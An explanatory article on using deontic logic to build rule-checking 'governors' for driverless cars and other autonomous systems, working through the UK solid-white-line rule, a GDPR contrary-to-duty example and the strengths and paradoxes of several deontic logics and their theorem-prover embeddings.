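# Using deontic logic to govern autonomous systems: legal and ethical reasoning for cars, smart homes and social robots

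## What it means to govern a machine by explicit norms

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern symbolic form in 1951, and computer scientists have since used it to write rules for machines to follow. One proposal is to equip an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a smart home or a social robot, with a separate component, usually called a governor. The governor assesses the system's intended actions, then allows, blocks or ranks them before the system carries them out. Its rules may come from law, ethics or custom, and people write them in advance in a deontic logic.

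Suppose a driverless car in Britain comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. Two white lines run down the middle of the road, and the one nearer the car is solid. The car's planner, the software that works out where to go next, proposes to steer over the line, pass the van and pull back in. The traffic sign regulations of 2016 cover this case in a part headed *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*. A vehicle must keep the solid line on its right. It may cross only if crossing is safe and is necessary for one of eight listed reasons, which include passing a stationary vehicle. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* has the same exception in plainer words, "provided the road is clear".

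A car programmed with the rule but not the exception will wait behind the van. Sarah Thornton, then a doctoral student at Stanford, told New Atlas that if the software treats the double line as a strict constraint, the car has to come to a complete stop. In the US, the exception can also lie outside the traffic code, where a programmer who encodes only that code would miss it. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way. The car may have violated the traffic code without breaking the law, because it did what was necessary to avoid a collision and kept its duty of care to other road users.

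### Obligation, permission and prohibition

A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do, whatever its source. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021), a survey of the field, separates norms from a system's mission. A self-driving car's mission, for example, is to reach an address, and norms limit how it gets there. Norms differ in force. Where The Highway Code uses MUST NOT, in capitals, it cites the statute behind the rule, but it uses only "should" for leaving a two-second gap on a fast road. Anyone who encodes these rules for a machine has to decide whether a "should" counts as an obligation.

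Norms need their own logic because they can be violated. A car whose brakes fail may run a stop sign, and the norm still applies to it. Shea-Blymyer points out that a logic of necessity cannot express this. If "the car stops at the sign" is necessary, then the car stops in every possible world, and there is no violation to describe. In deontic logic, the obligation to stop means only that the car stops in every ideal world, where all obligations are met, and the actual world may not be ideal.

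The definitions below follow Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. This paper, whose final version appeared in 2020, introduced LogiKEy, a framework for writing sets of norms and testing them by computer. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Prohibition (F) and permission (P) then need no new machinery:

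- F*p* = O¬*p*: an act is forbidden when it is obligatory not to do it.
- P*p* = ¬O¬*p*: an act is permitted when it is not obligatory to refrain from it.

So P*p* is the denial of F*p*. Standard deontic logic, the simplest modal logic of obligation, adds two axioms. Axiom K is O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*), which means that if *p* → *q* and *p* are both obligatory, so is *q*. Axiom D is ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*), which means that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. D is equivalent to O*p* → ¬O¬*p*, and ¬O¬*p* is the definition of P*p*, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

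The solid line already causes a problem in this system. Let *c* stand for "the car crosses the line". If the encoder writes the prohibition unconditionally as O¬*c* and the exception as P*c*, the two contradict each other, because P*c* is shorthand for ¬O¬*c*. One common repair is the conditional obligation, written O(*q*/*p*) and read "*q* is obligatory, given *p*". Logics built on it are called dyadic because the operator takes two statements. Let *e* stand for "crossing is safe, and necessary for a listed reason". The rule becomes O(¬*c*/¬*e*) and the exception P(*c*/*e*), which don't contradict each other because they apply in different circumstances. Conditional obligations also matter for contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect because another obligation has been violated. The other common repair is defeasible deontic logic, a rule language in which a norm holds unless a stronger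 rule overrides it. This is closer to the drafting of the British regulation, which makes a general requirement "subject to" a later sub-paragraph.

If permission is defined as the absence of prohibition, then in any one complete situation an act is either forbidden or permitted. But a written set of norms can imply neither F*c* nor P*c* for an act *c*. The logic does not determine how a governor should treat such an act, so the designer has to choose whether the governor allows everything it cannot prove forbidden or only what it can prove permitted.

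It also does not settle whether *e* is true. An encoder breaks *e* down into atoms, which are basic statements that are true or false in a given situation. A sensor can come close to measuring an atom such as "the vehicle ahead is stationary". "Safe" and "necessary" are harder to measure because they have what lawyers call open texture, meaning that whether they apply is a matter of judgement in each case.

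### The LogiKEy architecture

Benzmüller and colleagues depict the governor as an "ethical reasoner" that sits above the planner. It takes three inputs: the actions that the planner suggests, pointers to relevant data and knowledge about the situation, and one or more ethico-legal theories. An ethico-legal theory is a set of legal or ethical norms, with the definitions they need, in a formal language. The reasoner judges which actions are acceptable and provides an explanation. The system waits for this assessment before it executes the suggested actions, or at least those that its designers consider most critical.

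The paper doesn't work a driving example through the architecture, but the van example shows what the steps would be. The planner submits "cross the line and pass". The governor collects the facts: a solid line on the near side, a stationary van, and no oncoming traffic for some distance. It then runs a compliance check, which tests whether a situation or an intended action conforms to a set of encoded norms. If the facts make *e* true, the manoeuvre passes the check. If a lorry is approaching, *e* is false, O(¬*c*/¬*e*) applies, and the governor can return the rule and the missing condition as its reason. Benzmüller and colleagues list giving this reason as a separate task, non-compliance analysis. They also list tasks that don't involve a car, such as checking whether a regulation is consistent with itself or with another regulation.

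LogiKEy uses general-purpose theorem provers and model finders. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a statement, and a model finder searches for a situation that satisfies or refutes it. In LogiKEy, these tools work in higher-order logic, a classical logic that can quantify over properties as well as things. LogiKEy embeds a deontic logic by defining it inside higher-order logic, so that existing provers can reason in it. Users can therefore change the deontic logic without changing the prover, which is useful when nobody agrees on the right deontic logic.

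The planner may be a neural network, a symbolic search program or a mixture, because the governor checks the proposed action and not how the planner computed it. A manufacturer could therefore replace the planner and keep the rules. But the proposal has to be expressed in terms that the theory contains, a requirement the paper leaves aside along with other details of the architecture. If the planner outputs a stream of steering angles, something has to translate those into "the car crosses the line" before any norm can apply.

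### Where governors come from

The idea is older than LogiKEy and began with military robots. According to Communications of the ACM, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech proposed a project on ethical software for such robots to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and won three years of support. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the result, a "governor" named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The paper calls it a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control system and its actuators.

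One half of this governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, recomputing them every time the controller proposes a response. The other half tests those statements against stored constraints. One constraint, drawn from the laws of war, protects cultural property by prohibiting the robot from firing when it has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. In that case, the governor suppresses the shot, notifies the planning system so that the robot can replan, and warns the human operator.

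The governor first checks that no prohibition applies, then that at least one obligation to fire from the rules of engagement does. If both tests pass, it searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that keeps collateral damage low. An attack therefore does not go ahead if the rules merely permit it or do not cover it, which is a sensible default for a weapon.

Blocking every action that isn't a duty does not work for a car. No law obliges a car to overtake a van, and a governor with this rule would leave the car parked. Doing nothing can also break the law. The paragraph that restricts crossing the solid line also forbids stopping alongside it, with exceptions that include drivers who cannot go on because of circumstances outside their control. A car that waits behind the van therefore needs a compliance check too.

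Arkin and colleagues expected their design to carry over to homes and healthcare. They wrote their constraints in ordinary predicate logic because they thought the laws of war state fairly clearly what they require and forbid, but they expected deontic logic to suit the deeper reasoning needed in healthcare or in close contact with people. They built and tested the prototype in a simulator. They assumed that a robot could accurately tell targets from bystanders, while conceding that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, "if ever", the Department of Defense would adopt the system.

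### Why a separate layer, and not only training

Benzmüller and colleagues give three main reasons for adding an explicit layer of norms. It gives more control over the system's actions, supports explanations that users can follow, and helps engineers verify the system. All three are plausible, but each covers less than it may seem to. The layer controls only the actions it intercepts. Its explanations give the grounds for its verdict, not why the planner proposed the action. Verification can show that a verdict follows from the norms and the facts supplied, but if a camera has missed an approaching lorry, a verified system can still approve the wrong manoeuvre.

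The main alternative is to train the system to follow norms. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the goal of a behaviour from examples of it. A car trained this way can learn to obey traffic law without anyone encoding the law explicitly. The survey identifies three problems with this approach. Designers cannot easily enforce a norm directly, since they can only change the data. They have no principled way to translate a rule in ordinary language into a training procedure. And they have no clear method to work out how the learned norms interact or how new data will affect them. Adding norms as penalties and constraints in a controller's objective solves the first problem but, according to the survey, leaves the other two.

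The survey dates from 2021, and the complaint about ordinary language has weakened most since then, because language models now take instructions in plain English. The other two complaints are still fair. A developer can tell a model never to cross a solid line without good reason, but that instruction provides no proof of what the model will do. If the norm is explicit, the developer can at least derive its consequences or find any other norm that it contradicts. However, somebody has to write the rule, including its exceptions, and define every atom in it, whereas training can pick up regularities that nobody has managed to put into words.

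A machine can combine a learned planner with an explicit governor. This fits the scheme of Benzmüller and colleagues, who say that the planner should ideally have solid ethical competency of its own, with the governor as an additional check.

### What the authors set out to do

In the LogiKEy paper, Benzmüller and colleagues leave the study of deployment in autonomous cars, smart homes and social robots to future research. Their method has three layers (logics, ethico-legal theories and applications), and the paper offers a plan for the third: choose a scenario, choose a governor architecture (Arkin's is one candidate), load the theory and the reasoner into it, test it offline, and then test it in practice. The offline tests would show whether the governor answers sample queries correctly and at reasonable speed, but the paper reports no such tests.

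The paper reports two case studies. One is a small example from European data protection law, about what a company must do with personal data that it has processed unlawfully. The other is a computer-checked reconstruction of the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Neither involves a planner or a sensor. Work on the German road traffic act had begun in student projects. The paper describes handling simple examples like the data protection case as "only a relevant first assessment step", and makes libraries of increasingly complex benchmarks an important objective for later work. For a governor, such a library would naturally be made up of norm scenarios, which are test cases containing norms, facts and the verdicts that a correct reasoner should return. The solid line and the stopped van would make one scenario, and the same scene with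 a lorry approaching would make another.

Later work applies the framework to tasks that need no governor. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses it to check the reasoning of language models, with each logic as an interchangeable module, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) presents it as a teaching method.

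## Reasoning after a rule has been broken

When a person or machine violates a norm, a governor has to work out what is then obligatory. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after a violation, are common in law. For example, a borrower who keeps a book too long owes a fine, and a firm that breaks a contract owes damages. Standard deontic logic handles these obligations so badly that a governor built on it would be useless after the first violation. Several other logics handle them better, though each has drawbacks.

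### Obligation as truth in every ideal world

Standard deontic logic adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. Axiom K lets us infer O*q* from O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, and axiom D rules out having both O*p* and O¬*p*. Under the rule, called necessitation, if *p* is a theorem (provable without assumptions), then O*p* is a theorem too. This makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd but harmless by itself, since nobody can violate a logical truth.

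The usual models contain a set of possible worlds and a relation that links each world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it. O*p* is true at a world when *p* is true in all of that world's ideal worlds. K holds because if *p* → *q* and *p* are true in all the ideal worlds, so is *q*. D holds as long as each world has at least one ideal world. If a world had none, every statement would be trivially true in all its ideal worlds, so O*p* and O¬*p* would both be true.

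These models sort worlds only into ideal and not ideal. A world in which a company breaks the law and repairs the damage therefore counts the same as one in which it breaks the law and does nothing.

### The data-protection example

Benzmüller and colleagues built their test case around the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It has four statements:

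- A company must process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
- If the company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.
- If the company has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
- The company has processed this item of data unlawfully.

The first two statements come from the GDPR. The duty to keep data comes from elsewhere, such as an agreement between the company and its customer. The last statement is a fact about one item, which belongs to a European called Peter. A person reading the list would see no contradiction and would conclude that the company must erase the item.

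Let *lawful* stand for "the company processed the item lawfully" and *erase* for "the company erases the item". Leaving out the quantifiers and the condition that the GDPR protects the item, the paper's encoding in standard deontic logic is:

- O(*lawful*)
- ¬*lawful* → O(*erase*)
- O(*lawful* → ¬*erase*)
- ¬*lawful*

The trouble takes five steps:

1. The fact ¬*lawful* and the erasure rule give O(*erase*), by ordinary modus ponens.
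2. Axiom K turns the retention rule, O(*lawful* → ¬*erase*), into O(*lawful*) → O(¬*erase*).
3. Since O(*lawful*) is one of the norms, O(¬*erase*) follows.
4. O(*erase*) and O(¬*erase*) together contradict axiom D.
5. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including O(*kill Mary*).

Mary, another person in the encoding, has nothing to do with the data. Automated provers derived the contradiction within a few milliseconds and then proved that somebody ought to kill her. Even if a planner never proposed killing Mary, the governor would still be broken, because it could now prove that every action is both obligatory and forbidden. If it blocks whatever is forbidden, it blocks every action, including the erasure.

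Dropping axiom D allows for the conflicting duties people sometimes face, but it doesn't solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* shows that a single conflict still makes everything obligatory. The statement *erase* → (¬*erase* → *kill Mary*) is a tautology, so necessitation makes it obligatory. Applying K twice, with O(*erase*) and then O(¬*erase*), gives O(*kill Mary*) without using D.

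The fault may instead lie in the encoding, which puts the obligation operator inside the conditional in the erasure rule and outside it in the retention rule. Writing both rules the same way removes the contradiction, but one of them then follows from the other premises and adds nothing. If the encoder writes the erasure rule as O(¬*lawful* → *erase*), it follows from O(*lawful*), because "if unlawful, then erase" is trivially true in every world in which the company processed the item lawfully. By the same reasoning, O(¬*lawful* → *sell the data*) follows, so the rule gives the company no guidance. If the encoder instead writes the retention rule as *lawful* → O(¬*erase*), it follows from the fact that the company acted unlawfully, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. But the retention rule is a separate piece of law that nobody could have worked out from the fact of a violation.

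### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described this structure in 1963, using the example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, by Saint-Croix and Thomason, reproduces the example almost word for word. Going corresponds to lawful processing in the data example, and telling the neighbours corresponds to keeping the data.

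Two patterns of inference conflict here. Factual detachment derives an unconditional obligation from a conditional obligation and the fact that its condition holds, which is how the company got "erase". Deontic detachment derives one from a conditional obligation and the *obligation* to bring about its condition, which is how the company got "do not erase". Each pattern seems sound on its own, but a logic that accepts both without restriction, and also accepts D, will produce a contradiction whenever someone violates a norm that has this structure around it.

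Saint-Croix and Thomason argue that the conditionals are only part of the problem, because it also arises without them. Jones ought to help his neighbours but will not go, so he ought to tell them that he is not going to help. Standard deontic logic combines these into a single obligation to help his neighbours and tell them that he is not going to. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. The combined obligation is consistent, but no sensible adviser would recommend it.

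Saint-Croix and Thomason argue that "ought" depends on which options are still open, and they illustrate this with a card game. A queen and a two lie on the table, and Jones picks one of them in each of two rounds. He wins $500 if he picks the queen both times, $350 if he never picks it, $250 if he picks it only in the second round, and nothing if he picks it only in the first. Before the game starts, he ought to pick the queen in the first round. If he picks the two instead, he ought to pick the two again, for $350 rather than $250. Each piece of advice is correct when it is given, but a player who followed both would pick the queen and then the two, and win nothing. On their account, the statement that Jones has picked the two removes some outcomes from consideration, and the later "ought" applies to those that remain.

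### System E: ranking the worlds

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist's system E, the main logic that Benzmüller and colleagues work through, ranks worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones. A model consists of a set of worlds, a betterness relation between them, and an assignment of truth values to the atomic statements in each world. The conditional obligation O(*q*/*p*) is true when *q* is true in all the best worlds where *p* is true. The unconditional O(*q*) abbreviates O(*q*/⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is true in every world, so it requires *q* to be true in all the best worlds overall.

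In this notation the three norms become O(*lawful*/⊤), O(*erase*/¬*lawful*) and O(¬*erase*/*lawful*). Four combinations of facts are possible, and the following ranking satisfies all three norms:

| Rank | How the company processed the item | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | lawfully | kept it |
| 2 | lawfully | erased it |
| 3 | unlawfully | erased it |
| 4 (worst) | unlawfully | kept it |

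In the best world overall, the processing is lawful, so O(*lawful*/⊤) is true. The company keeps the item in the best lawful world and erases it in the best unlawful world, so the retention and erasure rules are also true. The fact ¬*lawful* holds in the worlds ranked third and fourth, so all four statements are true in each of those worlds. If Mary stays alive in all four worlds, O(*kill Mary*) is false, so the theory doesn't imply it.

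The norms only partly rank the possible worlds. A world where data is processed lawfully but erased must rank below one where it is processed lawfully and kept, but the theory doesn't determine whether it is better or worse than a world where data is processed unlawfully and then erased. This makes encoding easier, because the encoder can write down the norms without deciding how bad every possible outcome is.

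*Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) examines another well-known puzzle, the "gentle murder". It consists of four statements: you ought not to kill; if you kill, you ought to kill gently; killing gently is killing; and you do kill. In many deontic logics these statements yield an obligation to kill. The paper's proof procedure for system E finds a model with two worlds, a better one where nobody kills and a worse one where you kill gently. All four statements are true in the worse world, and there is no obligation to kill. The paper also proves that deciding whether a formula is valid in system E belongs to the complexity class co-NP, the same as for classical propositional logic, so ranking the worlds adds little to the worst-case complexity of reasoning. This result covers only the propositional version of system E, whereas the data example uses quantifiers over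 people and items of data.

### What system E costs

System E avoids the contradiction by giving up factual detachment, so O(*erase*) does not follow from O(*erase*/¬*lawful*) and ¬*lawful*. In the table, O(*erase*) is false because the company keeps the data in the best world overall. System E retains deontic detachment, because its axioms allow a step from O(¬*erase*/*lawful*) to O(*lawful* → ¬*erase*/⊤), which combines with O(*lawful*/⊤) to give O(¬*erase*/⊤). So a governor that has a record of the violation, but runs the unconditional query "is there an obligation about erasing this item?", will get the wrong answer for this company, namely that it must not erase the item.

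The remedy is to put the facts into the condition of the query. If the governor tests O(*erase*/¬*lawful*), it gets the right answer. The engineer must then choose which facts to include, and including too many can be as bad as including too few. System E also rejects strengthening of the antecedent, the inference from O(*q*/*p*) to O(*q*/*p* ∧ *r*). If it allowed this inference, the unconditional duty not to erase would also apply when the processing was unlawful. But without it, O(*erase*/¬*lawful*) doesn't imply a duty to erase when the processing was unlawful and today is Tuesday. A governor that put its entire database into the condition might therefore be unable to derive anything.

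Stronger systems restore some of this. Benzmüller and colleagues confirmed by computer that if the ranking is transitive, a duty that holds given *p* also holds given *p* and *r*, provided that *p* does not make it obligatory for *r* to be false. An encoder who accepts a transitive ranking can then add Tuesday to the condition if there is no obligation for unlawful processing not to happen on Tuesdays. The governor still has to prove that there is no such obligation, and it cannot infer this just because the theory does not mention Tuesdays.

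System E also puts no conditions on the ranking, which may even be circular. If the ranking has no best *p*-world, every O(*q*/*p*) is trivially true, much as everything is obligatory in standard deontic logic at a world with no ideal worlds. The system also has O(*p*/*p*) as an axiom, because the best *p*-worlds are all *p*-worlds. So given that the company processed the data unlawfully, it is "obligatory" that it did so. Ciabattoni and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated this axiom. In practice, a governor could ignore any obligation that merely repeats part of its condition.

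### Carmo and Jones: ideal and actual obligations

The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones wanted to recover the unconditional duty to erase. Their logic, published in several versions between 1997 and 2022, has a conditional obligation and two unconditional ones, called actual and ideal. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) gives the exact semantics. Each world has a set of *actual* versions, which are the ways things can still turn out, and a set of *potential* versions, which also includes the ways things could have turned out if the agents had decided differently. A function *ob* assigns to each set of worlds, or context, the propositions that are obligatory in it. A proposition is actually obligatory if *ob* makes it obligatory in the context of the actual versions and it is false in at least one of those versions,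 so there is still something to decide. An ideal obligation is defined the same way, with potential versions in place of actual ones.

Factual detachment returns in a restricted form. If O(*q*/*p*) holds, *p* is settled in all the actual versions, and both *q* and ¬*q* are still possible, then *q* is actually obligatory. In the data example, the unlawful processing is settled and the company can still erase the item or keep it, so it has an actual obligation to erase it. It also has an ideal obligation to have processed the item lawfully and kept it. The two obligations don't conflict, because they involve different operators, and the ideal one records what the company did wrong.

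The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Carmo and Jones's reading makes it too easy to get rid of an obligation, because what counts as settled depends partly on what the agents have decided to do. If you promise to help a friend on Friday and decide on Monday not to, your actual obligation is now to apologise, even though you could still change your mind and turn up. The same thing could happen in a governor that treated its planner's intended actions as settled facts. If a driverless car plans to cross a solid line, the governor would look up what a car ought to do given that it crosses, and might approve crossing slowly. System E has the same weakness if the engineer puts the proposed action into the condition. With either logic, the engineer has to make sure that only facts the system can no longer change count as settled.

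### Kjos-Hanssen's objection

There is a more serious problem with the conditions on *ob*. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proves that three of them bring back a version of the explosion. In words, they are:

- Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- If *q* is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either *q* holds or the narrower context does not.
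- An obligation persists in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it.

Take lawful processing as the general duty, and suppose that Mary's fate is independent of it, so that all four combinations are possible. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Lawful processing is obligatory overall.
2. Narrow the context to the worlds where the processing is lawful or Mary lives. Lawful processing is still possible there, so it is still obligatory.
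3. Widen the context again. It is now obligatory overall that either the processing is lawful or the narrower context does not hold. The only worlds outside the narrower context are those where the processing is unlawful and somebody kills Mary. So "the processing is lawful or somebody kills Mary" is obligatory.
4. Narrow the context to the worlds where the processing is unlawful. It is still possible to fulfil that obligation, so it persists.
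5. In this context, the only way to fulfil it is to kill Mary.

It follows that once the company has processed data unlawfully, it ought to kill Mary. Substituting "Mary lives" in the same proof shows that it also ought to spare her. Kjos-Hanssen gave an earlier form of the argument in a 1996 term paper, and Carmo and Jones responded by weakening a condition about combining obligations, but the newer proof doesn't use that condition. Kjos-Hanssen suggests that the second and third conditions belong to two notions of obligation, one on which anything guaranteed by the ideal outcome is obligatory and one on which only the ideal outcome itself is.

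Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, had already tested an earlier version of the data example, with a boss in Mary's place. Standard deontic logic produced an obligation to kill the boss. In Carmo and Jones's logic, the provers derived the duty to erase the data, and the model finder produced counterexamples to the duty to keep the data and to the duty to kill the boss. These answers are right, but the test used only unconditional obligations. Kjos-Hanssen's theorem concerns what is obligatory *given* the violation, and the Carmo and Jones logic they used satisfies all three of the theorem's conditions. If they had queried the obligation to kill the boss given unlawful processing, it would have come out true in every model where the boss's fate is independent of the processing. The LogiKEy paper acknowledges that Kjos-Hanssen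 found a limitation in this logic, though its reconstruction of Gewirth's argument uses an extension of the logic.

Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that a milder explosion remains in the revised system that Carmo and Jones published in 2022. Suppose a student can get any grade from A to F. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both contexts it ought to be "A or C". The revised system combines the contexts, so given any grade from A to D, it ought to be A or C. If an A is out of reach, this obligation persists because a C is still possible, so a student who could get a B, C or D ought to get a C.

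System E does not have this problem, because it rejects the principle that an obligation persists as long as it can still be fulfilled. It ranks B above C and D, so the best available grade is a B.

The 2026 paper also classifies all finite models of the strongest 1997 system, in a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. Each model has no obligations, only trivial ones, or exactly one forbidden world, in which case the only real duty is to avoid that world. With the four combinations in the data example, such a system can't make lawful processing obligatory, because that would rule out two worlds.

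### Starting from the rules

All of these logics define obligation in terms of possible worlds. A rival family starts from the rules themselves. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, who also co-wrote the LogiKEy paper, developed its best-known member, input/output logic. In this logic, a normative system is a set of pairs (*a*, *b*), each read "if *a*, then *b* is obligatory". The pairs aren't true or false. The logic is a procedure that takes the facts as input, applies the rules whose conditions they satisfy, and outputs the resulting obligations.

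The data example has three pairs: (⊤, *lawful*), (¬*lawful*, *erase*) and (*lawful*, ¬*erase*). With ¬*lawful* as input, the simplest version of the procedure triggers the first two and returns both *lawful* and *erase*. The company would then have to process the item lawfully and also erase it, which is the pragmatic oddity again. If the procedure also reuses its outputs as inputs, *lawful* triggers the third pair, the retention rule, and the output contains both *erase* and ¬*erase*.

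Input/output logic handles this with a second stage, which filters the output against a constraint. One natural constraint is that the output must be consistent with the facts. The procedure then finds the largest sets of rules whose output meets the constraint. Here it has to drop (⊤, *lawful*), because nobody can now make the processing lawful. The other two rules remain, but only the erasure rule is triggered, so the output is *erase*, an unconditional instruction that system E does not provide.

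Like some logics that treat rules as defeasible, the filter has the drawback of treating a broken rule as if an exception had overridden it. The company's duty to process data lawfully did apply, and the company violated it, but the filtered output doesn't show this. A governor can detect the violation by also running the unfiltered procedure and comparing its output with the facts. That output includes *lawful*, which the facts contradict.

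This approach suits law in several ways. Because the rules remain separate, a governor can report which rule produced an obligation, and an encoder can add or repeal a rule without reconsidering a ranking of worlds. The logic doesn't include the awkward principle that anything true is obligatory given that it is true. It can treat a permission as a rule in its own right, and not only as the absence of a prohibition, which is closer to how statutes grant permissions. It can also represent two conflicting rules without implying that everything is obligatory.

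Benzmüller and colleagues mention two further requirements for legal reasoning, taken from Palmirani and colleagues, that input/output logic supports. The first is to distinguish rules that prescribe conduct from rules that define legal concepts, such as what counts as property. The second is defeasibility, which allows a rule's conclusion to hold only presumptively. This is essential for encoding traffic law because it has many exceptions.

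The drawback of input/output logic is weaker tool support, at least when LogiKEy appeared. LogiKEy defines the truth conditions of one logic inside another, but input/output logic uses a procedure instead of truth conditions. The LogiKEy paper reports complete embeddings of standard deontic logic, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic, but only first experiments with two of the simpler input/output operations.

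### Why no single logic has won

Part of the explanation is that people want deontic logic to do two different jobs. The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, distinguishes reasoning about what is ideally the case from reasoning about what someone should do in the real world, and doubts that one logic can do both unless it has separate parts for them. A governor needs both kinds of reasoning. When it checks a plan before any violation, it should assume that the company will process the data lawfully and therefore prepare to keep the data. Deontic detachment gives that result, but after a violation the governor needs factual detachment. Saint-Croix and Thomason consider factual detachment much more important for practical reasoning, but they still look for a way to account for deontic detachment.

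Known puzzles are also an unreliable test of a logic. Carmo and Jones listed nine requirements for any solution to Chisholm's paradox, including consistency, the independence of the four statements, the ability to represent a violation and the avoidance of the pragmatic oddity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their logic meets all nine. It still implies that a company that has mishandled data ought to kill a bystander. The requirements concerned how a logic should treat the statements in the puzzle, and the flaw only appears when someone adds an unrelated one. Tests of a logic for a governor should therefore include irrelevant atoms such as Mary, and should query them both with and without the violation in the condition.

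People disagree partly because they are trying to model different things. Saint-Croix and Thomason are interested in how English works, so they want "if" and "ought" to combine in the ordinary way, without a special two-place operator. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025) share that aim and propose another logic, in which conditionals can take a third truth value besides true and false. An engineer who writes norms directly in a formal language has less reason to care about English grammar and more reason to care about exceptions. Ciabattoni and colleagues call system E's account of exceptions minimal, and think a better one needs two rankings of worlds, one by how good they are and another by how normal they are.

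Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to stay open "for quite some time", and they designed LogiKEy so that users can swap one logic for another. That is reasonable for research, but a working governor has to run on a particular logic, and the choice can change its verdict. For example, system E and input/output logic with its filter give opposite answers about whether the company must erase Peter's data, unless the engineer mentions the violation.

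## How a theorem prover checks a set of norms

Writing a theorem prover for a single deontic logic is slow, specialist work. To avoid doing this for every logic in the previous section, Benzmüller and colleagues use embeddings, which translate each logic into higher-order logic so that existing tools can do the proving.

### Translating one obligation

In a deontic logic, a statement can be true in one possible world and false in another. The embedding therefore treats a statement as a property of worlds. "The car crosses the line" becomes *c*, a function that returns "true" for worlds where the car crosses and "false" for the others. Connectives turn such functions into new ones. For example, ¬*c* is true in exactly the worlds where *c* is false. An obligation operator also turns these functions into new ones, which higher-order logic allows because its definitions can take functions as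 arguments.

System E also needs its ranking of worlds. Let R(*w*, *y*) mean that world *w* is at least as good as world *y*. The conditional obligation then has a one-line definition:

O(*q*/*p*) = λ*x*. ∀*w*. [*p*(*w*) ∧ ∀*y*. (*p*(*y*) → R(*w*, *y*))] → *q*(*w*)

The notation λ*x* stands for the function that takes a world *x* and returns the truth value of what follows, and ∀*w* means "for every world *w*". The square brackets pick out the best *p*-worlds, which are the worlds where *p* is true that are at least as good as every other such world. The whole line requires *q* to be true in all of them, which is the truth condition of system E written in higher-order logic.

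Take the British rule about the solid white line, O(¬*c*/¬*e*), where *e* stands for "crossing is safe, and necessary for a listed reason". The translation takes three steps:

1. Put ¬*e* for *p* and ¬*c* for *q* in the definition.
2. Unfold the negations, so that (¬*e*)(*w*) becomes ¬*e*(*w*).
3. Assert that the result is true in every world *x*. Since *x* does not occur on the right-hand side, it drops out.

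What remains is:

∀*w*. [¬*e*(*w*) ∧ ∀*y*. (¬*e*(*y*) → R(*w*, *y*))] → ¬*c*(*w*)

This formula contains no deontic symbol, so a prover can work on it without special methods for handling obligations. Suppose *e* is false in exactly two worlds, one where the car stays on its side of the line and one where it crosses. If the first is strictly better, it is the only best world and the formula is true. If the two are equally good, the formula is false because the car crosses in one of the best worlds.

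The complete embedding of system E, including quantifiers over people and things, takes about 30 lines of code. Someone encoding norms can still type O(¬*c*/¬*e*), because the software expands the definition in the background.

A norm holds in every world, but a fact about the present case should hold only in the world that represents the actual one. If an encoder asserted "the car crosses" in every world, together with an unconditional ban on crossing, there would be no world in which the car obeys. No world could then be best, and every unconditional obligation would be trivially true in system E.

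### What a faithfulness proof covers

Such a definition is easy to get wrong. An encoder who wrote R(*y*, *w*) instead of R(*w*, *y*) would pick out the worst worlds, and the provers would derive duties to do terrible things. A faithfulness proof guards against such errors. For system E, it shows that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic, so the provers cannot prove anything that is invalid in system E. Benzmüller and colleagues make faithfulness the main test of success for the logic layer of their method.

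They proved faithfulness for system E with pen and paper, so the code could still differ from what they proved. They acknowledge this and also recommend testing against benchmarks. In 2020, however, they knew of no other prover for dyadic deontic logics with quantifiers, so they had nothing to compare theirs with.

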